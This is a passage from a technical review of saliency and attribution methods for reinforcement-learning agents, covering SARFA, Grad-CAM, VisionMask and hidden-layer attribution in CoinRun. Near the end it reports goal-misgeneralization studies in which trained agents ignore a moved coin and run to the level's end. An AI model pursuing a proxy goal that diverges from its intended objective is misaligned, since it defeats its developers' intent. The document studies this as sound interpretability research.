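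Object maps score only objects that have a template, so other objects and features such as an empty corridor get no score. The score also uses the Q-value of a single action, so it is high for anything that improves the whole situation, even an object that has no bearing on which way to go.

### SARFA: scoring the effect on the choice

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) tried to correct this in *Explain Your Move* with SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), a rule for scoring perturbations that works with different ways of altering the input. Huber and colleagues note that it can use the blur for Atari and the removal of pieces for board games. SARFA is an attribution method only in the broad sense, since its scores do not add up to the output.

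The motivating example is a chess position in which White's bishop move traps a rook and a queen. White's own queen has no part in the tactic, but removing it greatly lowers the expected result of every move, so the older scores mark it as important. Puri and colleagues wanted a score that captures both specificity and relevance. A feature is specific if removing it lowers the expected result of the chosen action more than it lowers the others'. It is relevant if its removal does not mainly change how the other actions compare with one another.

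For specificity, they apply a softmax to the Q-values and measure the drop in the chosen action's share P when the feature is removed:

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â).

For relevance, they apply a softmax to the remaining actions only, before and after the change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D measures how far the second distribution is from the first, and it is 0 if they are identical. They then compute

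K = 1/(1 + D) and S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp).

The last expression is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either of them is low.

Suppose an agent's Q-values for "left", "right" and "stay" are 2, 1 and 0, so it goes left. The table shows the effect of removing one of three things from the frame. The plain change is the drop in the Q-value of "left", which Iyer and colleagues use as their score.

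| Removed | New Q-values | Plain change | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display of remaining lives | 0, −1, −2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ball | 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Obstacle on the right | 2, 2, 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The display of lives has the highest plain score, but its SARFA score is zero because removing it lowers all three Q-values equally. The ball is important under both scores. The scores differ again for the obstacle, which doesn't affect the Q-value of "left" but makes "right" a worse option.

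SARFA also doesn't fully discount the obstacle. According to Puri and colleagues, a feature that only changes the values of other actions should not be salient, yet the obstacle scores 0.33. If removing it raised the Q-value of "right" from 1 to 5, it would score 0.69, well above the ball. K lowers the score only a little when there are just two other actions, and more when there are many, as in chess. It is also debatable whether the obstacle should be discounted at all. Someone who asks why the agent went left instead of right would probably accept "because there was an obstacle on the right" as an answer.

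Another weakness is that the relevance term, K, has almost no influence on the map when an agent's Q-values lie close together. Δp is then tiny, and the harmonic mean of a tiny number and a much larger one is about twice the tiny number. With three actions and a Q-value gap of 0.04, removing the gap gives a Δp of about 0.009, and halving K from 1 to 0.5 would lower the score by only about 1%.

Most of the evidence for SARFA comes from chess. Forty players of moderate strength solved puzzles with or without maps of the moves chosen by Stockfish, a chess program:

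| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The gain with SARFA is considerable, but the figures for the older methods need some caution because the paper describes the maps of Iyer and colleagues as marginally better than none, while its table shows them as far worse than none. In another test, three strong players marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched their choices better than the older methods' maps did. Both tests show that the maps pick out pieces that matter to people solving the puzzle, but they do not establish that the same pieces mattered in the program's calculation. For Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, the comparison consists of example pictures in which SARFA's marks cover less of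 the screen.

### Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation on Atari agents

To apply Grad-CAM, which weights the channels of a convolutional layer by their average derivatives, to an agent, researchers need only replace the class score with the score of an action. *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning, a Review into Current Methods and Applications* (2022) describes an early use by Joo and colleagues, on A3C agents playing several Atari games in 2019. They concluded that the maps could help experts more than the general public, because interpreting them takes background knowledge. *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games* (2019) used Grad-CAM on three games, partly in the hope that people would trust agents whose decisions came with a visual justification. According to the same review, Dao and colleagues later applied it to snapshots from three games.

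*Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) compares six gradient-based methods on agents for Breakout and Seaquest. The agents included two A3C networks and two networks with separate value and advantage streams. The methods were the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM, the product of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, and two variants that discard negative gradients when computing Grad-CAM. The paper calls a map stable if its highlights appear in most frames of a video.

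Plain gradients were too noisy to be very useful. Guided backpropagation gave the most stable maps and marked most of the objects in both games. Grad-CAM worked best on the first convolutional layer, but its maps often came out inverted, with the objects dark and their surroundings bright. It also missed the oxygen bar and the collected divers in Seaquest, and the place in Breakout where the ball was about to break through the wall. Averaging over positions may be the cause, because it can cancel a channel's weight or make it negative in networks with a dense layer.

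The most important finding of Rosynski and colleagues is that the objects Grad-CAM highlighted had no relation to the action the agent chose. Grad-CAM is supposed to produce a different map for each output, so they expected it to emphasise a particular fish when the agent swam away from it or attacked it. A map can therefore mark every object that a person would consider important and still not indicate which of them led to the decision. Similarly, they note that one agent's value stream was sensitive to the oxygen bar, although the agent never learned to surface for air.

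The maps were more successful as a debugging tool. During development, one network scored more than 3,000 points in Seaquest, about as many as a comparable network that worked properly, so its score did not reveal a fault. Guided backpropagation showed strong but chaotic gradients in the value stream. The researchers then found two programming errors there, a wrongly connected layer and a mistake where the two streams merge. This is better evidence than the appearance of a map, because the map led to a prediction they could check in the code. One Grad-CAM variant also showed recognisable objects after 325 episodes of training, well before the rewards revealed any learning at about episode 1,500.

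For another Seaquest agent, the guided map was brighter on fish at the agent's own depth than on other fish. The agent stayed in a narrow band of water and shot left or right at whatever approached. Rosynski and colleagues concluded that it had memorised a routine and would perform poorly if fish arrived from other directions. The map is consistent with that conclusion, but so is the agent's visible behaviour, and only a modified game could test the prediction.

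### Computation and unfamiliar frames

Perturbation methods need only an agent's inputs and outputs, so they work even for programs without gradients, such as Stockfish. But they must rerun the agent for every altered frame.

| Method | Computation for one frame |
|---|---|
| Gradient or guided backpropagation | 1 forward pass and 1 backward pass per output |
| Blur at every fifth pixel of an 80 × 80 frame | 257 forward passes |
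| Blur at every pixel | 6,401 forward passes |
| Masking k objects | k + 1 forward passes |
| RISE, which covers the frame with N random masks | N forward passes |

Greydanus and colleagues' method takes 257 passes per frame, one for each point in a 16 × 16 grid and one for the original frame. An episode of 2,000 frames therefore takes 514,000 passes, though the same passes yield both the policy map and the value map. Iyer and colleagues count 2k passes for k objects, but the program can reuse the original frame's result for every object. SARFA adds no passes to those its perturbation method requires, because each pass of a Q-network outputs the Q-values of all the actions. The computation is modest for a small Atari network, but matters more for many episodes or a much larger network.

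A more serious difficulty with altered frames is that the agent learned from frames the game can produce, and none of those contain a half-blurred ball. If the output changes when an experimenter blurs the ball, the agent may depend on the ball's position, or the network may be responding erratically to an unfamiliar image. Greydanus and colleagues objected that gradients leave the range of realistic images, but the same objection applies in a weaker form to their own method. Puri and colleagues acknowledge the problem for SARFA. They had to forbid the removal of kings in chess, and in Pong their method can erase the paddle, which leaves a screen that never occurs in play.

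Painting over an object is safer when the object could be absent in actual play. A Ms. Pac-Man screen with one pellet missing is ordinary, since the agent eats pellets all the time. But removing objects can't show that an absence matters. Puri and colleagues give the example of an empty file in chess that a rook can attack along. An experimenter would have to add a piece to measure the file's importance. Puri and colleagues also point out that removing one thing at a time ignores combinations. If either of two ghosts is enough to block a corridor, removing one leaves it blocked, and the map may mark neither as important.

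### Frame stacks and memory

A network that receives four frames has four maps for each moment, one for each frame. In Rosynski and colleagues' guided maps of a Breakout agent, values were positive at the ball's former position in the older frames and negative around its current position. Adding the four maps would cancel out much of this, so the researchers usually showed only the map for the latest frame, which hides how the network uses motion.

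Grad-CAM produces a single map for the whole stack of frames because the first layer's filters combine them. In Breakout, the map showed a trail of the ball's recent positions, so a person can see where the ball came from. Some of those marks come from earlier frames, so it would be a mistake to read the whole trail as part of the current screen.

Perturbation has a similar problem. If an experimenter blurs the ball in only the newest frame, the older frames still show it, and the network may be able to extrapolate its path. Blurring the same spot in all four frames does not help much, because the ball was elsewhere in the earlier ones. To remove the ball from the whole stack, the program has to track its position in each frame.

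Greydanus and colleagues used recurrent agents, whose memory the blur does not alter. In a first attempt to measure the role of this memory, they shrank its stored values by 1% and recorded how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle, though they warned that it might be unusually sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. They found no clear pattern in Space Invaders.

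Rosynski and colleagues scaled the colours of the guided maps either frame by frame or over the entire video. Scaling each frame separately made the video flicker, because the brightest pixel in every frame had full brightness, however small its gradient. Scaling over the whole video made the transitions smoother and kept frames with weak gradients dim. The researchers took dim frames as a sign of situations that the agent had rarely met.

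### Masks that a second network learns

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024) argues that blurring one region at a time ignores how regions work together. An agent shown only the regions that such a map highlights may choose a different action. The paper's method, VisionMask, trains a second network to highlight regions that are enough for the agent to choose the same action.

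The second network has the architecture of DeepLabv3, a program that outlines objects in photographs. For a frame s, it outputs one mask m for every possible action, with a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The program uses the mask to mix the frame with a reference image r:

masked frame = m·s + (1 − m)·r.

It also makes the opposite mixture, which keeps only what the mask leaves out. In Zuo and colleagues' tests, the game's background gave better results as the reference than the other fillings they tried. The agent's weights stay fixed while the second network learns from three penalties:

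- The masked frame for the chosen action should lead the agent to choose that action, and the masks for other actions should not.
- The opposite mixture should leave the agent with equal probabilities for all actions.
- The average value of each mask should be close to a preset level.

Without the last penalty, the second network could succeed by keeping the entire frame. The penalty grows when a mask is either too small or too large, so the amount of highlighted area depends largely on how the penalty is set. A small bright region therefore doesn't show that the agent uses little of the screen. The second penalty assumes that the agent's default is to give every action equal probability. This would be wrong for an agent in Super Mario Bros. that runs right on an empty screen because that is usually best.

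Zuo and colleagues tested VisionMask on six environments, including Super Mario Bros., Seaquest, a driving simulator and the 3D game VizDoom. They compared it with Greydanus and colleagues' blur method, SARFA and three methods from image classification. The first version of the paper reported a 30.08% higher F1 score for reproducing the agent's original actions from the selected pixels, and 14.9% higher insertion accuracy, which measures how well the agent's choice returns as the program restores the map's highest-ranked pixels.

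These are real gains on a sensible test, but VisionMask was trained for almost exactly this test and the perturbation methods were not. A network that learns to make the agent repeat its action may also find masks that work for the wrong reason, since the edge of a mask can create a shape that was not in the frame and the agent may respond to that shape. Once trained, the mask network needs only one pass per frame, but each new agent requires a new mask network, which must be trained by backpropagating through the agent.

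Judging a map by whether it reproduces the agent's actions also has a more general problem. Agents are trained to collect reward, and some actions affect reward much more than others. Wang and colleagues observed that in many states the choice of action has no effect on what happens next. Suppose one mask preserves the agent's action in 95 of 100 frames but fails in the five where a car is about to hit the agent. Another preserves only 80, but all 20 failures occur on an empty road. The first mask reproduces the actions better, but an agent that played with it would crash.

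A test of reward consistency would compare the agent's usual score with its score when it plays whole games seeing only masked frames. This test suits the question of what the agent needs to succeed, so it would favour the second mask, which keeps that information. But it would be a poor test for explaining a mistake. If a distracting object makes the agent turn the wrong way, a mask that hides the object may raise the score even though it omits the cause of the action. Action matching is better suited to explaining why the agent took a particular action.

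### Gradients through a simulated game

All the methods so far explain a network's output at one moment, but its actions also change later frames. Ordinary backpropagation can't trace that influence, because the game program between an action and the next frame has no usable derivative. *Saliency as causality*, a web article marked as an unfinished draft, proposes replacing the game with a neural network that imitates it.

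In outline, an action logit z at the next step depends on the present frame xₜ by two routes. One passes through the agent's memory h, and the other through the action aₜ and the frame that results from it:

dz/dxₜ = (∂z/∂h)(∂h/∂xₜ) + (∂z/∂xₜ₊₁)(∂xₜ₊₁/∂aₜ)(∂aₜ/∂xₜ).

A map made with the real game lacks the second term, which covers influence that passes through the environment. The draft gives the example of an agent that presses a light switch. The light then affects the agent's visual units, even though no connection inside the network leads from the action to those units. With a differentiable simulator in place of the game, backpropagation can trace influence through both the network and the environment over many steps, so a researcher could map what contributed to a whole sequence of actions.

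The draft applies the idea to CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. The simulator is a generative network that contains the trained agent, with the agent's weights fixed, and learns to produce sequences of play. In one example, the agent jumps over a buzzsaw at the twentieth step, and the saliency map marks the buzzsaw shortly before the jump. The draft also reports that swapping the patterns of activity associated with buzzsaws and harmless boxes in the agent's memory made the agent jump onto buzzsaws much more often.

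That intervention would be strong support, but the article contains no figures for it. The statistics and most of the pictures are still marked "TODO", so readers can't yet check the results. The draft also lists substantial limitations. The simulator worked on a version of CoinRun with black backgrounds and sometimes continued the game after the agent had reached the coin, and a model of that size seemed unable to simulate a more complicated game. The simulator followed only the agent's most probable action at each step, which excludes rarer behaviour. Any map made this way would describe the agent in the simulated game, so an error in the simulator could appear in the map as a cause of the agent's behaviour.

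## Attribution to hidden layers in a CoinRun agent

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues also studied a CoinRun agent, applying attribution to a hidden layer instead of the input pixels. They divided the agent's value estimate among detectors for coins, buzzsaws and enemies, and used the shares to explain particular mistakes. They then edited the network to test whether the agent would lose the abilities they expected from the detectors' labels.

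### The game and the network

The agent starts at the left of a level and runs and jumps toward a coin at the right end, its only reward. It has to avoid stationary buzzsaws, enemies that move left and right, and lava at the bottom of chasms. It can walk past boxes or stand on them. OpenAI's *Quantifying generalization in reinforcement learning* describes CoinRun as simpler than platform games such as Sonic the Hedgehog but still a challenge for state-of-the-art algorithms. A program generates each level at random, so an agent that had memorised a few routes would fail on new levels.

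The network receives one colour frame of 64 × 64 pixels, or 12,288 numbers. It has no memory and no frame stack, so the game paints two small squares in the top left corner whose shades indicate the agent's horizontal and vertical velocity. A white left square, for example, means that the agent is running right at full speed. Because the input is a single frame, importance does not have to be divided among several frames.

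The network has five convolutional layers. The first has 16 channels and 7 × 7 filters, and the others have 32 channels and 5 × 5 filters. Pooling follows every convolution except the second. Two dense layers of 256 and 512 units lead to a value estimate and nine action logits.

Hilton and colleagues chose this design partly to make the network easier to interpret. They started from an existing architecture, removed the connections that let information bypass a layer, and replaced max pooling with a smoother kind. Using five convolutional layers instead of twelve seemed to matter most, and it concentrated the object detectors in the third layer. Each position in that layer depends on a patch of 24 × 24 pixels, so it can respond to an object and its surroundings. Larger agents that weren't designed to be interpretable may spread the same detectors over many layers.

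After about 2 billion time steps of training, the agent failed roughly 1 level in 200. The coin is worth a fixed amount, so the value estimate is effectively the probability of finishing the level, discounted by a factor of 0.999 per step. If the agent is certain to collect the coin in 100 steps, the value estimate is about 90%.

### From activations to labelled objects

The method splits the network at the third convolutional layer. Let A(x) be the layer's activations for a frame x, and let F be the rest of the network up to the value estimate, so that

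V(x) = F(A(x)).

Hilton and colleagues then proceeded as follows:

1. They applied integrated gradients to F, with the activations in place of pixels and zero as the baseline.
2. They repeated this for a few thousand frames, sampled at long intervals while the agent played.
3. They used matrix factorisation to find a few combinations of channels that account for most of the attributions.
4. They looked up the frames in which each combination was most active, cut out the patches around those positions, and named the combination after what they saw.

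The attribution to the layer is

A(x) ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(αA(x)) dα,

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The result has one signed number for every position in every channel. A positive number is "good news", since it raises the estimated chance of reaching the coin, and a negative number is "bad news". By completeness, the numbers sum to V(x) − F(0). The sum is only approximate in practice because the researchers evaluated the gradient at ten points, α = 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. The same ten points left a quarter of the total unaccounted for in the two-input example, though a smoother function would give a smaller error.

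Zero is easier to justify as a baseline here than for pixels, because a zero in this layer means that a unit has detected nothing, while a black pixel may be part of an object. However, probably no game screen would set every unit to zero, so F(0) is the network's output for a state unlike those it normally encounters. Hilton and colleagues report that F(0) was of the same order as the average value estimate. The attributions therefore roughly explain why the network's value estimate for the current frame is higher or lower than average.

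Matrix factorisation needs a table of numbers. Each row of this table is one position in one frame, and each column is one of the 32 channels. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates the table M by a product of two smaller tables that contain no negative numbers:

M ≈ WH.

With four factors, H has four rows, each giving a weight for every channel. W records how much of each factor is present at each position. Attributions can be negative, so Hilton and colleagues put the positive parts and the sizes of the negative parts in separate rows. For example, an attribution of −0.06 becomes 0 in one row and 0.06 in another. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* recomputed the factors for each image, but Hilton and colleagues compute them from thousands of frames, so a colour in the display keeps its meaning from one frame to the next.

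They could have factored the activations instead, and they tried this too. Invented numbers for three channels show why the results differ:

| Channel responds to | Typical activation | Average slope of the value estimate | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of a platform | 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Coin | 2 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Buzzsaw | 3 | −0.02 | −0.06 |

Factorisation reduces the total error, so it mainly captures the largest numbers in the table. With only two factors, factorising activations would use one for platform edges, which have the largest activations, whereas factorising attributions would use both for the coin and the buzzsaw, which affect the estimate more.

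The real network behaved similarly. Four factors from its attributions corresponded to buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. The first four of 16 factors from its activations corresponded to short walls, the speed squares or the screen's left edge, long walls, and the ends of platforms. Coins and buzzsaws appeared further down the list of 16, so factoring the attributions mainly helps when the display has room for only a few factors. It also makes the choice of factors depend on the value estimate, so a detector that affects which action the agent takes, but hardly affects the agent's chance of finishing, could be missing from the display.

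Most of the factors were close to single channels, which makes them easy to edit, but their labels are not exact. Hilton and colleagues found that the coin factor also responds to a white speed square in the top left corner. Coins never appear in the left half of the frame, so one channel can represent both without ambiguity. A reader who sees the "coin" colour in that corner might wrongly conclude that the network had mistaken the square for a coin.

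The labels rely on examples from the game because feature visualization, the usual alternative, failed. This method generates an image to excite a chosen unit, but beyond the first layer it produced only clouds of colour. The researchers tried shifting the image during generation, penalising extreme colours and retraining the agent on randomly generated sprites, but none of these helped. They suspect that CoinRun requires little visual skill and that the network recognises objects by small arrangements of pixels. Such shortcuts work on game screens but produce unpredictable responses to other images.

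### Explaining failures and hallucinations

Hilton and colleagues built an interface that shows the attributions over a whole episode, beside the value estimate and the agent's actions. They used it to examine a few levels that the agent failed. In one, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent drifted too far right, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late to avoid. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. In a third, the platform it was about to land on had moved below the visible area.

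The lack of memory explains much of this, since a hidden buzzsaw has no effect on a network that receives only the current frame. The researchers selected these cases by hand and note that failures often also involved an unlucky draw from the action probabilities. The examples show that the interface can lead to plausible explanations, but they do not show how often those explanations are correct.

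To find errors more systematically, they searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the agent's own estimates had predicted. Such a moment means either that something unexpected happened or that the estimate was wrong. They found two cases in which the network appeared to detect an object that was not there:

- The value estimate rose from 95% to 98% for one time step. The attribution pointed to a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background, which happened to be next to a wall and activated the coin detector.
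- The value estimate fell from 94% to 85% for one time step. The agent, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, activated the buzzsaw detector. There was a real buzzsaw in the frame too, but most of the negative attribution lay on the agent.

Both errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour. A map over the pixels could have marked the curved shape, but it would not have suggested that the network was treating the shape as a coin. The main practical advantage of attributing the value estimate to a layer with recognisable detectors is that it can suggest such an explanation. To confirm it, one could repaint the curved shape in the background colour, run the network again, and see whether the estimate returns to 95%.

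### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

The researchers did carry out an intervention on the network itself. If a factor detects buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent run into more buzzsaws without making it worse at anything else. Let v be the factor, written as a list of 32 channel weights. The matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes whatever part of the activations lies in the direction of v. Suppose there were only two channels, with activations of (5, 5), and v were (0.6, 0.8). The part along v is 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 5.6), so (0.8, −0.6) remains. If v were (1, 0), the result would be (0, 5), which is the same as deleting the first channel. Hilton and colleagues built P into the filters of the next layer, so that this layer could no longer use the chosen factor. Since the factors were nearly single channels, the edit came close to deleting one channel.

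The researchers made separate edits for buzzsaws and for enemies moving left, and tested each network on 10,000 levels. The figures are the percentages of levels the agent failed, grouped by what it collided with.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
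| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with buzzsaws invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edit for buzzsaws made failures at buzzsaws about 34 times as common but did not increase other kinds of failure, as general damage to the network would have. The edit for enemies moving left was less selective, because failures from enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%. Hilton and colleagues point out that enemies can change direction.

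When the game made buzzsaws invisible, the original network failed at them in 32.20% of levels, as the last row of the table shows. Invisibility raised the failure rate by 31.8 percentage points and the edit raised it by 12.4, so the edit had only about 39% of the effect of complete blindness to buzzsaws. Repeating the procedure brought this to no more than about 50% before the agent's other abilities suffered. The network therefore has other ways of detecting buzzsaws, which the labelled factor does not include. The 39% does not measure the factor's share of the information about buzzsaws, because an agent that detects them faintly might still dodge most of them. Still, the result shows that a display can identify a real detector and omit much of what the network uses for the same purpose.

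This is much stronger evidence than the appearance of a map, since the label led to a specific prediction about behaviour on thousands of levels. It most directly supports the label. The factors from the activations also included one for buzzsaws, so a researcher might have found a similar channel without computing attributions. To test the attributions themselves, one could remove many different channels and check whether those with larger shares of the value estimate have larger effects.

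### The diversity hypothesis

Recognisable detectors appeared mainly in the third layer, and only after training on many levels. CoinRun randomises the arrangement of objects, but it draws them from a small set of pictures and keeps the same rules. The layer that was easiest to interpret locates objects, and the game varies where it places them. Earlier layers seemed to have memorised colour patterns, and later ones mixed objects in ways the researchers could not decipher.

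Hilton and colleagues connected these observations in what they call the diversity hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network usually develops features that people can interpret at some level, such as colour patterns, objects or rules of play, if and only if its training varies enough at that level. They argue that a network trained on a narrow set of situations can memorise them, and the memorised details do not correspond to anything a person would name. With more variety, the network needs features that also work in new situations, and people can often recognise such features. They expect varied training to produce interpretable features often but not always, since a feature must also be useful for the task.

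An agent trained on only 100 levels seemed to illustrate the problem. Its value estimate rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how many steps remained, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects. To measure the trend, the researchers trained two agents on each of seven different numbers of levels. Two researchers independently scored eight features per agent on whether the feature consistently marked the same objects and whether its effect on the value estimate made sense. For each number of levels, the table gives the two agents' average for unseen levels completed, and the average and range of the four sets of interpretability scores.

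| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20.0% | 3.8–52.5% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 12.8% | 6.3–22.5% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14.4% | 10.0–21.3% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35.0% | 23.8–45.0% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68.1% | 53.8–90.0% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 84.7% | 75.0–90.0% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 83.8% | 70.0–96.3% |

All the agents completed more than 99% of the levels they had trained on, so performance in training would not have revealed the difference. The proportion of interpretable features rises most between 1,000 and 10,000 training levels, where performance on new levels also improves greatly.

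The scores are not fully reliable. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Neither knew how many levels an agent had trained on, but they could sometimes guess, because a smooth value estimate suggested memorisation. They also stopped scoring once the trend seemed clear, which introduces selection bias. Hilton and colleagues call the results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

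Another difficulty is that the scoring rule counts against a feature if background objects affect the value estimate, because they should be irrelevant to the game. But a network that has memorised its levels may use the background to identify its position. A map that marks the background would then be accurate, and the low score would reflect an undesirable strategy rather than an unreadable network. Some of the trend could therefore come from agents learning more sensible strategies.

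### Sparse shares, unexpected signs and outlier frames

Hilton and colleagues describe three oddities in the attributions, one of which is that very few units account for most of the total. In one frame, the top ten pairs of position and channel held more than 80% of the total absolute attribution. An exact plot would therefore show a few bright specks. The interface spreads each speck into a circle over nearby positions, so that its area indicates its strength. This makes strong and weak contributions easier to compare, but a large circle does not mean the network uses everything beneath it.

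Another oddity is that some contributions have the wrong sign. Coins usually count as good news and enemies as bad news, as expected. But in the same frame, the buzzsaw detector had a positive contribution at one position and a negative one right beside it. The researchers' best guess is that the cause is correlation between features. They give the example of the coin and the long wall that both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the value estimate ought to rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. If the coin contributes c and the wall contributes w, training requires only that

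c + w = 2.

The network might learn (1, 1) or (3, −1), and the −1 makes the wall look bad for the agent. Both pairs produce the same estimates on every training level. An attribution method could report either pair correctly, but a person who read the −1 as "the agent dislikes walls" would still be wrong.

The attributions were especially erratic in frames where an unusual event made the network output an extreme value, and these are often the frames people most want explained. When the network mistook the agent for a buzzsaw, most features had substantial positive and negative contributions at the same time. Hilton and colleagues had no good explanation for the mixed signs. A large part of the attribution in such frames often lay outside the chosen factors, and the interface shows this part as a "residual". The factorisation gives every frame equal weight, so a few strange frames have little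 influence on the factors.

### The agent that ignored a moved coin

The equation c + w = 2 has another solution, (0, 2). A network with these contributions would assign value to the wall and none to the coin, but this would not be apparent on any level with the coin at the wall. Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 ordinary levels, then separated the coin from the wall by testing them on levels with the coin in a random, reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, collecting it only if it was in their way. Similarly, an agent trained in mazes with cheese always in the top right corner still went to that corner after the cheese had been moved.

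The researchers call this an objective robustness failure, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues something other than the reward. The behaviour became less common when they placed the coin randomly in some of the training levels. They tested proportions of 2%, 3%, 6% and 11%.

This raised a question about Hilton and colleagues' attributions, which had shown positive contributions from the coin. Koch and colleagues first checked the network from *Understanding RL Vision* and found that it also ignored the moved coin. So positive attribution to the coin on ordinary levels did not mean that the agent would pursue the coin elsewhere. The attribution described the value estimate, and only on levels where the coin and the wall appeared together.

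The researchers then applied the same attribution tools to levels where the coin had been moved, and the coin generally no longer received positive attribution. Factoring the attributions from these levels also gave no clean coin detector. Several factors combined coins with buzzsaws or coloured ground, which suggests that the network's response to a coin may have depended on the coin's surroundings. They considered these results somewhat inconclusive. A plot of the value estimate over one episode was clearer, showing a possible reaction to the coin but a much larger rise when the far wall came into view.

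Hilton welcomed the experiments and agreed that the agent is best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but he raised several points about how the researchers had computed the attributions:

- The network had trained on the original version of CoinRun, while the modified levels came from a later version without the speed squares. The coin's position was therefore not the only change.
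- The researchers had used the modified levels both to choose the factors and to compute the attributions. The coin detector might still have contributed to the value estimate, but too weakly for the factorisation to select it.
- A smaller contribution from the coin could mean that the early layers detected it less strongly, or that the later layers gave the detection less weight.
- The example patches show only the most extreme cases. A factor that gives coins a small weight could still have coins in most of its examples.

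Hilton's point about a smaller contribution follows from the definition of an attribution as an activation multiplied by an average slope. If a coin's contribution falls from 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 to 0.03, the activation may have halved to 1, or the slope may have halved to 0.015. In the first case, the network fails to recognise the coin in its new place, while in the second it recognises the coin but gives it less weight. Hilton thought both were probably involved. He suggested selecting the factors on ordinary levels and then computing their attributions on the modified ones. This would separate a change in the contributions from a change in the display.

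The missing speed squares probably matter. The agent relied on them to judge its own motion, and the coin detector responded to one of them, so removing them could have changed both the detector and the value estimate even if the coin had stayed where it was.

### Pixel maps and interventions in the later version

In the 2022 version of their study, Koch and colleagues used gradient maps over the pixels instead. They differentiated the value estimate with respect to the input, averaged the result over the three colour channels, divided by the largest absolute value in the map, and blurred it. They call the results attribution maps, although the numbers are gradients and do not sum to the value estimate. Averaging also means that derivatives of opposite sign can partly cancel. Derivatives of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.3 at one position average to about −0.07, whereas the maximum rule of Simonyan and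 colleagues would give 0.7.

The signs were puzzling here too. Buzzsaws sometimes had a positive influence on the value estimate, so the researchers considered only the size of the attributions. The wall at the end of the level was prominent on both ordinary and modified levels, while the coin, enemies and buzzsaws were occasionally prominent. Koch and colleagues concluded that the maps alone suggested only that the wall was more important than the coin, and they could not rule out that the coin also mattered somewhat.

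Interventions were more conclusive. In a sample of 950, the coin had no discernible effect on the value estimate. The experimenters also made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall would have had a reason to stop there. The actor seems to have simply learned to go right, while the critic's estimate depends on the wall.

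This partly revises the earlier conclusion that the actor and critic had learned to favour the same substitute for the coin. Their substitutes coincide on every ordinary level, because going right leads to the wall, and differ only when the agent can pass through it. Even an accurate map of the value estimate could not have shown what the actor had learned. The hidden-layer method can also be applied to action logits, but a large contribution from the wall to the "right" logit would not show what the agent would do after passing the wall.

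### Later work on the same game

Other researchers have reproduced the behaviour, but independent repetitions of the attribution analysis are harder to find. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained on ordinary levels typically ignored a coin placed in the middle of the level and continued to the end. Training with coins spread evenly over the last 20% of each level was enough to make an agent pursue coins anywhere. This supports the idea that the perfect correlation between coin and wall during training caused the failure.

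*CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, shows how easily a success rate can mislead about whether an agent is pursuing the coin. A normally trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. To show that an agent values the coin, an experimenter has to place it where collecting it requires a detour.

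*Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (Filan, 2024) is the closest later study of what a CoinRun network represents, though it examines reward models rather than agents. Each network received two successive frames and learned to predict the reward, which was 10 when the agent reached the coin and 0 otherwise. The training and test data contained about a million transitions from a trained agent's play. The two main networks had average squared errors of 0.046 and 0.038 on the test data, compared with 0.92 for always guessing the average reward.

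Despite these low errors, Filan found no sensible representation of whether the agent had reached the coin. Images generated to maximise the predicted reward contained abstract coloured shapes and had an average predicted reward of 700, although no real reward exceeded 10. The networks also predicted high rewards for random pixels, and for some hand-edited frames they predicted no reward when the agent was touching the coin. Linear probes, which estimate a quantity as a weighted sum of a layer's activations, did not accurately recover the distance between the agent and the coin.

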